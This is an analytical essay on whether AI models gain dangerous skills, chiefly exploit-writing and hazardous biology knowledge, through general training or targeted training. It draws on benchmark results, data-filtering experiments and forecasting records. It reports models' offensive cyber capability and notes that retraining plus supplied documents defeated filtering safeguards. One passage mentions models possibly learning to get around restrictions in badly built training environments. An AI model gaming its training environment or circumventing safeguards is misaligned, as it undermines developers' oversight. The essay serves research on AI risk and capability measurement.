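If a model adding two four-digit numbers has an independent 80% chance of getting each of the answer's five digits right, it gets the whole answer right only 33% of the time. As the model improves, a test that accepts only perfect answers will therefore show almost no progress and then a steep climb, while a test that gives credit for each digit will show steady progress. The same arithmetic applies to Epoch AI's lists of requirements, where a single miss fails the whole task.

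Schaeffer and colleagues rescored answers from the GPT-3 family with a measure that gave partial credit, and the improvement became much smoother. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that were largely all-or-nothing.

The argument doesn't cover every case. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that differences in how much practice the models had explain the sudden rise on MMLU, whereas the choice of scoring rule does not. The all-or-nothing rule is also sometimes the one that matters to users. An organ technician who follows a diagnosis that is right in four steps out of five may still take apart the wrong wind chest. Steady improvement in a skill can therefore suddenly change what people can use it for, even if the developer hasn't changed how it trains the model.

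### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at attacking computer systems that the company decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic gave selected partners access so they could find and repair flaws in important software.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, which Anthropic published the same day, that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and noted that the same improvements make a model better at repairing software. If they are right, this is the most important known case of a dangerous capability arising through spillover.

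Their best-known evidence of a jump is a test in which a model receives known flaws in an old version of the Firefox web browser and must write a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, so they are not 181 separate discoveries. All 250 attempts drew on the same collection of flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's normal protections. When Anthropic removed the two most useful flaws, Mythos Preview still did much better than earlier models, so those two flaws don't fully explain the improvement.

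Tests that Anthropic did not design support the same conclusion. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated company had no staff defending it, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

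University researchers led the development of two harder tests after the announcement. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks in one of them, ExploitGym, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran these trials, but the tasks came largely from outside the company.

### How far ahead of the trend?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind Epoch's general capability index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in scores since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Mythos Preview has a clear lead on several of the newer and harder tests.

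A larger model, a better general training method or a large purchase of security tasks could each have produced a 7-month lead over the trend, so an outsider can't tell the cause from the lead alone. The trend also doesn't show what a company could achieve without targeting security, because some of the earlier models that define it may have had security training too.

The index mostly measures how well a model can exploit a flaw that someone has already found. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a breakthrough at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations in May 2026 were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mythos Preview also found only one minor flaw in curl, software that people had already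 checked heavily, including with other AI tools.

The clearest jump came in exploiting security flaws rather than finding them, which is useful evidence about the skill's origin. Exploiting a flaw requires unusual tricks that a normal programmer rarely needs, while finding one is close to ordinary code review, which companies train heavily. If the skill had come only from better programming, one might expect the largest gains in finding flaws.

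GPT-5.5 soon reached 71.4% on the AI Security Institute's expert-level security puzzles, close to Mythos Preview's result. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took this as a sign that such skills are a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Similar results from two companies make it less likely that one had a method the other lacked. But both companies could have started training their models on security in the same year, just as both had earlier trained them on mathematics and programming.

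### Beren Millidge's explanation

Soon after the announcement, Beren Millidge, who had compared buying RL environments to the era of expert systems, offered a different explanation. He suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model that a company seriously trained with RL for cyberattack and defense, though he calls this highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

He gives several reasons why such training would have been easy. There is a huge amount of free software to practise on, and checking by computer whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic already had the systems to train models on long programming tasks. It had also been building security tests for years to check whether its models were dangerous, and could have turned those tests into training tasks with little extra work.

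Millidge's main evidence is that the scores are uneven. Mythos Preview improved enormously on security and substantially on programming, but less in most other areas, and it was behind existing models in some. In his experience, a larger pretraining run brings modest gains across many fields, while a spike in one field usually means somebody trained for it. He thinks programming practice had already made the model skilled enough for RL on attacks to start working, which fits Qu's finding that RL helps only where a model already succeeds sometimes.

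The pattern is also compatible with Anthropic's account. If security skill comes from programming skill, security and programming should be the two areas that improve most, and they were. The size of the security gain is harder to interpret because an exploit fails if any step fails. If an exploit takes 30 independent steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 85% to 99% would raise the success rate for the whole exploit from about 0.8% to 74%. That is close to the change on the Firefox test, where 2 successes in 250 attempts would be 0.8% and 181 would be 72%. Going from 15 errors in 100 steps to one is a large improvement, but it need not have come from security training.

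Anthropic knows much more about its training than Millidge does, but the wording of its denial does not rule out his explanation. A company could truthfully say that it did not explicitly train a model to write exploits even if it had trained the model to repair security flaws, which often involves showing how someone could exploit them. The disagreement is about whether Mythos Preview had only related training or also had field training.

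Other explanations fall between the two. Some commentators suspect that models learned the skill by accident in badly built programming environments that rewarded them for getting around restrictions. Breunig (2026) argues in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?* that companies deliberately cultivated the traits that make a good attacker, such as persistence, skill with computers and the ability to coordinate with other agents.

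### What Anthropic has said about later models

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic states that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any skill in this field likely comes from general improvement. It similarly attributes the smaller Claude Sonnet 5's security skill to general capability. Anthropic has also said that it avoided such training for Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5.

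Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are a useful pair because the company claims it didn't target security in either. The table compares them with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: at least partial control, out of 250 attempts | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox: working exploit, out of 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench, a test on flaws in the Chrome browser: complete exploits, out of 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
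| CyScenarioBench, a private test of long simulated operations | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |
| AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack: completed, out of 10 attempts | Not reported | 8 | 6 |

If Anthropic's statements are accurate, spillover raised the number of working Firefox exploits from 22 to 131. That is strong evidence that better programming and reasoning can make a model much more dangerous without deliberate security training. It also makes Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview more believable, since Opus 5 had 131 successes to Mythos Preview's 181.

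The Firefox results are also a real example of Schaeffer's argument. Opus 5 gained partial control about a quarter more often than Opus 4.8, but it produced working exploits six times as often, mainly because it was better at turning partial control into a working exploit. Opus 4.8 did so in 13% of cases, Opus 5 in 60%, and Mythos 5 in 98%.

That last difference favours Millidge's view. Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at getting a foothold. It was also almost as good at finding flaws on Anthropic's internal test of unguided searching, where it had some success on 79.4% of targets, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5. But it produced a complete exploit on only 4 targets, while Mythos 5 did so on 13. Anthropic describes the two models' scores on many other tests as comparable. A specific gap in exploitation between models of similar general ability is what we would expect if Mythos 5 had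 been trained for it and Opus 5 had not.

But the two models may differ in other ways, such as size, which could matter more for a long chain of difficult steps than for most benchmarks. The gap also disappears in the AI Security Institute's network simulations, where an early version of Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and, on a harder network, got one step further than any previous model. These attacks rely mainly on outdated software, wrong settings and reused passwords, so they depend less on skill at writing exploits and more on patience and planning.

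Opus 5 may also have gained from incidental data. Its pretraining data ran to May 2026, after Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so the data could have included public discussion of either. The model was also trained partly on text from other models, which could have contained some of what they had learned about security. Gains from these sources would count as spillover under the definition used here, but they would be less impressive than a skill that grew out of programming alone. The smaller gain on CyScenarioBench, whose tasks are private, is consistent with some help of this kind, but it could equally mean that long operations are harder to improve at.

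Outsiders can learn much less from Anthropic's cards for the Mythos models. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, describes the training data as a mix of public information, public and private datasets, and text from other models. Mythos 5.1 wrote a working Firefox exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, and its *System Card* (2026) gives essentially the same description of the training data. The summary and the introduction to the security chapter in each card contain no denial of security training like the one for Opus 5.

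This silence isn't necessarily an admission. The same parts of Mythos Preview's card also contain no denial, yet Anthropic published one elsewhere on the same day. Private datasets could include thousands of security tasks or none.

Most plausibly, both explanations are partly right. General progress can probably explain most of the skill at finding flaws and a large share of the skill at exploiting them, because Opus 5 acquired both. The Mythos models seem to have had some further advantage in exploitation. Security training could well be the cause, but Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to rule out a larger model or a better general method.

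### What would settle such disputes

The simplest remedy is for developers to disclose their training tasks. A useful disclosure would give the number of RL tasks in each field and their share of training time. For security, it would list tasks that reward finding, repairing and exploiting flaws separately, because a company that says it did not train for attacks may still have trained its model to find and repair flaws. It would also explain how the developer selected pretraining data, since a list of RL tasks would not have included OpenAI's chess filter.

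Companies have good reasons not to publish all the details of their training, since these would help competitors and perhaps attackers. But they could show them to outside reviewers in confidence. Anthropic has done something similar for Mythos Preview's general capabilities. It attributed the model's unusually rapid progress to research advances that it would not describe publicly, and reports that external reviewers received more detail. The same reviewers could check a claim about security training and publicly state whether it was accurate.

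A list of training tasks would show whether a company had targeted a skill, but not how much of the skill came from the targeting. A company could estimate that by saving copies of the model throughout training and giving each one the same private tests. Suppose a model solves 2% of security tasks after pretraining, 40% after RL on ordinary programming and 45% after RL on security. Most of its skill would then be spillover from programming. If the scores were instead 2%, 5% and 45%, most of the skill would come from targeting, although the security training might not have worked without the programming training before it.

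One example already hints at how informative such scores could be. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at security as GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that partners received in April. Some people had concluded that the model was nothing special because they were looking at the early version's results. The training between the two versions evidently mattered a great deal, and a list of its tasks would narrow the dispute considerably.

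A copy of a model saved just after pretraining may fail a test because it doesn't know how to use the testing software, even if it has much of the relevant knowledge. Giving every copy the same small amount of practice, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would make comparisons between stages of training fairer. If a company mixes programming and security tasks in a single run, no copy saved during that run will show the effect of only one of them.

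The most convincing evidence would come from a data ablation, which compares models trained with and without one kind of material, as in the accounting comparison suggested earlier. The developer could start from the copy saved after pretraining and repeat only the RL stage, replacing the security tasks with other programming tasks so that the total amount of training stayed the same. Anthropic's account would be essentially right if the new version wrote 170 working Firefox exploits instead of 181, and Millidge's would be if it wrote 20.

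Leaving out security tasks would not change the pretraining data, and a model trained on thousands of articles about computer security has already learned something about attacks. Removing those articles too is a separate and harder experiment. A developer could start with smaller models, for which the whole procedure is affordable, and check whether the skill lost by leaving out security tasks grows or shrinks as the models get larger. If the loss shrinks steadily, the largest models would depend least on having been trained to attack.

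## Can a developer leave a dangerous skill out of a capable model?

A developer can keep a lot of specialised knowledge out of a model by removing text about it from the training data. Skill at attacking computer systems is harder to leave out, because models seem to pick up much of it while learning to program.

Removing material from the training data is also a data ablation, so a skill that survives it probably came from more general training. But the result can mislead, because a skill may survive if the filter missed relevant text, or disappear if the filter removed general material the model needed.

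### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download and change. A company can block dangerous requests to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded, so Moonshot tried to weaken the model's hacking skills before release.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training continued. The company traced this to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks among the RL environments. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

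Moonshot then tested the released model against a version trained without the cuts. Each model received real software with a recently disclosed flaw, as both source code and a finished program, along with a short hint. It had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for the older Kimi K3 and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the published scores.

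| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if there were 21 tasks | Chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 | About 13% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 | About 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 | About 48% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 | About 54% |

All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test very probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the model scored two tasks lower with the cuts, which could easily be luck. The ten-task gap between the released model and K3 is much harder to explain by luck.

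The score rose 57 points above K3's with the security data and 48 points without it. Those gains imply that general training supplied five-sixths of the improvement, but this share may be too high because scores near 100% have little room to differ and three attempts at each task hide some failures. The last column corrects for this by assuming that all tasks are equally hard and that attempts are independent. On that measure, the cuts removed more than a quarter of the improvement.

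The released model also differs from K3 in much more than the removed data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more post-training, including RL across hundreds of fields. Greater persistence, better use of tools or better programming could each have made it better at hacking. These would all be spillover, provided the filter caught the security material. There is some reason to doubt that explanation, because the score on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks rose only from 56.0% to 61.2%. When an attack has many steps, a small improvement in programming can lead to a large improvement in hacking, but leftover security data could also lead to a large improvement.

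Moonshot also started from K3, which had already solved a third of the tasks, so the new model kept whatever security skills K3 had. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a developer stops adding security training, but not what a model could do if none of its training data covered security.

Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. But the original reinforcement learning mix included security tasks, which count as training in the field even if Moonshot meant them to teach defence.

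K3 itself provides less clear evidence. NIST reports that in tests by British and American government institutes, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this weakness to an accusation by a US official, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If so, K3's training data may have included plenty of good programming but few attacks, since Anthropic blocks most requests for them. That would support the investment view, but the accusation is unproven and K3 could be weaker for many other reasons.

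### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried to limit the security skills of Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, about a week after announcing Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote in its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" these skills, which means reducing them without reducing others. The announcement doesn't describe the method, so Anthropic may have removed data, trained the model against the skills, or both.

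Other skills clearly improved. Anthropic reports notable gains in difficult software engineering, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports a rise from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents. The security scores in the table come from the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, and from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the next model in the series. All the security scores were measured without the filters that block dangerous requests.

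| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of security puzzles | 96% | 96% | Not run |
| CyberGym: reproducing a known flaw | 74% | 73% | 79% |
| Firefox: at least partial control | About 23% | 35% and 45%, in two reports | 69% |
| Firefox: working exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% |

Scores on three of the four measures barely changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, even though the newer model was a much better programmer, which is what we would expect if the reduction had worked. On ExploitBench, the test on flaws in the Chrome browser, Opus 4.7 earned about 3.6 of 16 possible points, hardly more than the 3.3 of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Cybench was too easy to show much change, and partial success on Firefox rose a good deal. Anthropic has also not published scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction, so nobody outside the company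 can say how much difference it made. Moonshot's comparison, though small, is more useful in this respect.

Any reduction was short-lived. Opus 4.8 wrote working Firefox exploits about seven times as often as Opus 4.7. Opus 5, which Anthropic says it did not deliberately train on security tasks, succeeded in 52% of attempts. Either Anthropic stopped holding the skill back, or general progress outweighed its efforts to do so.

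Blocking requests worked far better. With Anthropic's filters on, Opus 4.7's score on CyberGym fell from 73.1% to 7.1% and Opus 4.8's from 78.8% to 1.0%. Neither made any progress on Firefox. But the models still had the skill, so this protection works only while Anthropic controls access to them.

### Filtering biology out of pretraining

Removal has worked much better for hazardous knowledge of biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some learned from ordinary data and others from data without biology documents that could help someone cause harm.

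The researchers used a list of key terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter removed all flagged documents, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small model to check the flagged documents from the final stage and keep the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

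The researchers measured the effect with the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. The ordinary model got about half the answers right, compared with a quarter for guessing. The filtered models had little of this knowledge, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. Related abilities may suffer, though, because a filter that works by key terms also removes plenty of ordinary biology.

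O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps, because the knowledge is still in the model and a little training recovers it. A filtered model has much less to recover. If the discarded documents were of average length, the stricter filter removed about 47 billion tokens, so the 300 million tokens amounted to less than 1% of what was removed. Much of the removed text was harmless, so this is only a rough guide to how much a model would have to relearn.

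Results from small models may not hold for large ones, which might work out missing facts from related material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with models that spanned a hundredfold range in scale. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a history article with one medical paragraph could keep the rest. This removed as much medical skill as discarding documents did, with less damage to other skills.

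Filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the largest, it caused a 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine: the filtered model kept some medical skill, but only about as much as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. This trend is the opposite of what the strong spillover view predicts. If general ability could replace missing medical text, larger models should have suffered less from losing it.

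### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. They lacked the facts themselves but could still read a text and reason about it. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material partly made up for this weakness, but no combination of safeguards tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing text.

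*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still lists online retrieval as a limit on what filtering can guarantee. This limit matters more now than it did for the small models of 2025, because current models can search the web by themselves and read hundreds of pages. Filtering still hinders a person who doesn't know what to look for, or a model that can't access the material, but it offers little protection against someone who already has the right documents and needs help understanding them.

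### Why facts are easier to remove than method

The seemingly contradictory results in biology and security are consistent if a model needs both facts and correct reasoning, as in the earlier example of well-documented and undocumented trades. The table applies the same calculation to filtering, again with invented figures.

| Situation | Has the facts | Reasons correctly | Solves the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
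| Ordinary training, no documents supplied | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Text on the subject filtered out | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Text filtered out, but documents supplied | 100% | 80% | 80% |

On the biology questions, the filtered models fall in the second row. Moonshot's hacking test is closer to the third, because the model could read the source code of the program it was attacking. That code contained most of the facts the model needed, so removing security texts could hurt it only by weakening its reasoning about code, much of which a model can learn from ordinary programming.

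A developer can find documents about a particular virus by searching for its name, but no single word identifies the habit of tracing a value through a program until something goes wrong. Millions of ordinary bug reports contain that habit, and removing them all would make the model a much worse programmer. Similarly, a filter could easily delete the names of a pipe organ's parts, but a model that had learned to find faults in cars could still follow the organ builder's manual.

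Hacking involves some specialised facts, such as known tricks for getting around a browser's protections. Removing those facts from a model should reduce its ability to exploit flaws more than its ability to find them. Opus 5 fits this pattern, since it was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Biology also depends on methods, particularly the practical skill of making an experiment work, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

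The contrast between facts and method is therefore plausible, but these experiments don't isolate it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered small models from the beginning of training and gave them questions to answer. Moonshot filtered only the later training of a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters and gave it software to attack. A fairer comparison would filter both biology and security from the start of the same model's training, then test each subject with and without documents. If the contrast is real, filtering should remove less skill in security than in biology, and supplying documents should restore far more of the lost skill in biology than in security.

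Even a developer that could leave a dangerous skill out completely might not want to, because its customers may need the same skill. Anthropic lets every user of Opus 5 search source code for security flaws, since programmers need to do this to write safe software. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the person asking often doesn't have the source code and is more likely to be an attacker. A filter on requests can separate these two uses, but it would be very hard to train a model that could find flaws in source code but not in compiled programs.

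## How should a forecaster treat a skill that no company is pursuing?

A forecaster should estimate three things separately: the chance that someone will target the skill, the chance of success if they do, and the chance of success if nobody does. Most published forecasts of AI progress combine these into one number, which makes it hard to tell why a forecast was wrong. These forecasts are still worth studying because some of them concern skills that few companies had reason to pursue.

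### What researchers expected in 2016

In mid-2016, 352 machine learning researchers answered a survey about the future of AI (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). For each of 32 milestones, at least 24 of them estimated when it would become feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach the milestone in less than a year if it chose to. The researchers were therefore estimating the chance of success if someone targets the skill. Reviewers have mostly had to score these forecasts on whether anyone actually reached the milestone, which is a stricter test.

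The table shows five milestones with little commercial value. Most of the outcomes come from Levermore (2023), who scored all 32 forecasts in February 2023, and from the later tests described below.

| Milestone | Survey's 50% date | What happened | Kind of system that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | Models were still well behind a human player in 2025 | Neither |
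| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Feasible by early 2023 | Specialised |
| Beat professional testers at every Atari game | 2025 | Early, by one account | Specialised |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades in high school | 2026 | About 2023, though reviewers disagree | General |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes' practice | 2028 | People still learn much faster | Neither |

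A forecaster estimating the chance that someone will target a skill should count universities, hobbyists and prize-seekers as well as companies. Researchers built specialised programs for poker and Atari, even though almost nobody would pay for them, because games have clear scores and winning brings publicity. The survey's organisers counted the Atari result as an early success in *Atari early*, but Levermore counted it as unmet.

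Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, and the survey's probabilities implied about 9. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which skills would come first. Their main mistakes were to expect text and programming milestones too late and games and robotics milestones too early.

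### Angry Birds and the history essay

In Angry Birds, the player launches birds from a slingshot to knock down towers and hit the pigs inside. Academic teams had entered specialised programs in an annual contest, but in 2017 people still beat them all, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a later review of the survey, found that the Angry Birds forecast was the only one whose outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence interval.

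General models didn't succeed either. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on 34 levels. Each model saw a screenshot and chose the angle and power of the shot. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cleared 14 levels, compared with 22 for a human player and 6 for random shots. The newer Claude Opus 4 cleared only 11. The models had trouble planning one shot to weaken a tower for the next. These models are now well over a year old, and newer ones play some computer games well, so a new test might go very differently.

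The same study shows how easily a tester can mistake a high score for spillover. GPT-4o-mini succeeded at every simulated billiards task by hitting the ball as hard as possible along the most direct path to a pocket. The simulation had no randomness, so a shot that happened to work once worked every time. The model showed no sign of controlling where the cue ball went next, which is the main skill in billiards.

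*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a follow-up to the 2016 survey, noted that language models might already be able to write a school history essay but that nobody seemed to have tested them. In early 2023, Levermore still counted this milestone as unmet, while Asterisk's review counted it as met. If Asterisk is right, general models met it about three years before the 2016 survey's 50% date. No company had much reason to target school history essays, but many wanted models that write well, so this is spillover from related training.

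Forecasts made much closer to the event could also predict it too late. A commenter on a copy of Levermore's article, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, pointed out that researchers surveyed in 2022 put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months.

Progress in learning new games has been slower. NYU's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games* reports Julian Togelius's finding that people learn unfamiliar games far faster than any AI model. The ten-minute milestone isn't overdue, but a similar one is. The survey gave a 50% chance that by early 2023, AI could beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and Levermore counted this as unmet in February 2023.

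### Bryan Caplan's economics exams

ChatGPT got a D on the economist Bryan Caplan's labor economics midterm from autumn 2022. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that AI would probably do the same. He bet Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029.

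Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, Caplan reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. This was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He suspected that his blog post about the exam had entered the training data, though friends assured him that it hadn't. He then gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course, and it got the highest score, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded the labor economics answers himself and also gave an A, but the margin was too small for him to be sure that GPT-4 could win the bet.

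No company was targeting Caplan's exams, but a general model passed them far sooner than he expected. He relied on a base rate for how often technologies live up to their promises. The D that a model had already earned was more informative, because 73% was an A and the model didn't need to improve very much to reach it.

The result didn't extend to every economics exam. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that when another professor gave GPT-4 nine questions from recent finals in a second-year course at the University of Rochester, it scored 4 out of 90. A forecast that "AI will pass university economics exams" would have been right or wrong in 2023 depending on which professor's exam was used, so a forecaster needs to name the exact test and pass mark.

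### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students, and about 8% of contestants win gold. In November 2021, two well-known researchers on AI risk estimated the chance that an AI would win gold under contest conditions by 2025. Paul Christiano put it below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano worked out how much the result should affect his and Yudkowsky's reputations. Taking Christiano's forecast as exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, an observer who had trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight after an AI won gold. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. Christiano later agreed that observers shouldn't apply this literally, since neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

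Specialised systems came close to a gold medal first. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, which trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of mathematical statements, and a companion system for geometry. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into formal language beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

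In 2025, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points within the time limit, working in ordinary language. In 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned the first perfect score by an AI, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that an investor gave the 2026 problems to four other AI systems and that all four scored a perfect 42.

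Yudkowsky's forecast was the better one, but laboratories had been spending heavily on mathematical reasoning, so its success does not show that general models soon catch up with specialised ones in every field. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind gave its model extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and problem-solving data, a collection of good solutions, and hints about Olympiad problems.

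A Google DeepMind researcher later said that a version without Olympiad problems or instructions got the same score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. OpenAI's Alexander Wei likewise said that his team had not relied on a narrow method built for the task, as quoted in Willison's (2025) *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. These statements make it less likely that the companies trained for this particular contest, but they may still have targeted mathematics, because a laboratory can apply a general method to many mathematics problems. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5% on the same contest.

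Christiano partly separated effort from success, giving a 50% chance of solving one type of hard problem "conditioned on a serious effort". But his headline forecast combined the two in one number, so the gold medals don't show whether he underestimated how hard laboratories would try or how well they would do.

### Combining the three chances

The three estimates combine as follows:

chance that the skill arrives = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *u*

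Here *t* is the chance that someone targets the skill, *s* is the chance of success if they do, and *u* is the chance of success if nobody does. Suppose the forecast is that by the end of 2029, a general model will find the cause of at least 70% of 200 unpublished pipe organ faults. The figures below are invented. The two columns differ only in *u*, which is 35% for someone who expects some spillover and 2% for a supporter of the investment view.

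| | Some spillover | Investment view |
|---|---|---|
| Someone targets it and succeeds | 20% × 80% = 16% | 20% × 80% = 16% |
| Nobody targets it, but the skill arrives | 80% × 35% = 28% | 80% × 2% = 1.6% |
| Total | 44% | About 18% |

With these figures, *u* deserves most of the forecaster's attention. Because the forecaster sees an 80% chance that nobody will target the skill, raising *u* by ten percentage points adds eight points to the total, while raising *s* by the same amount adds only two. For a popular field such as programming, where *t* is close to 100%, *u* has little effect on the total.

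The same figures show how much a result should change someone's mind about the two views. If the skill arrives and nobody knows whether anyone targeted it, that result is 2.5 times as likely under the spillover forecast as under the other (44/17.6). If an audit shows that nobody targeted it, the result is 17.5 times as likely (35/2). If someone did target it, both forecasts gave an 80% chance of success, so the result doesn't favour either. The Olympiad golds are close to this last case, so they should affect estimates of *s* much more than estimates of *u*.

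Failure is weaker evidence than success. If nobody targets organ diagnosis and the skill doesn't arrive, the odds shift toward the investment view by a factor of only 1.5 (98/65), because failure was also more likely than not under the spillover forecast. About seven independent failures like this would balance one clear untargeted success.

### Choosing the chance of untargeted success

The quickest way to improve an estimate of *u* is to try current models on about twenty real cases. If they already solve half, a 70% target three years away looks easy. If they solve none, the forecaster should find out why, since a lack of audio input, for example, is a much smaller obstacle than a lack of knowledge.

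A forecaster should raise *u* when there is written data about the skill, especially if it records people doing the work. Models had far more material to learn from for history essays than for a rare organ switching system whose maker published nothing.

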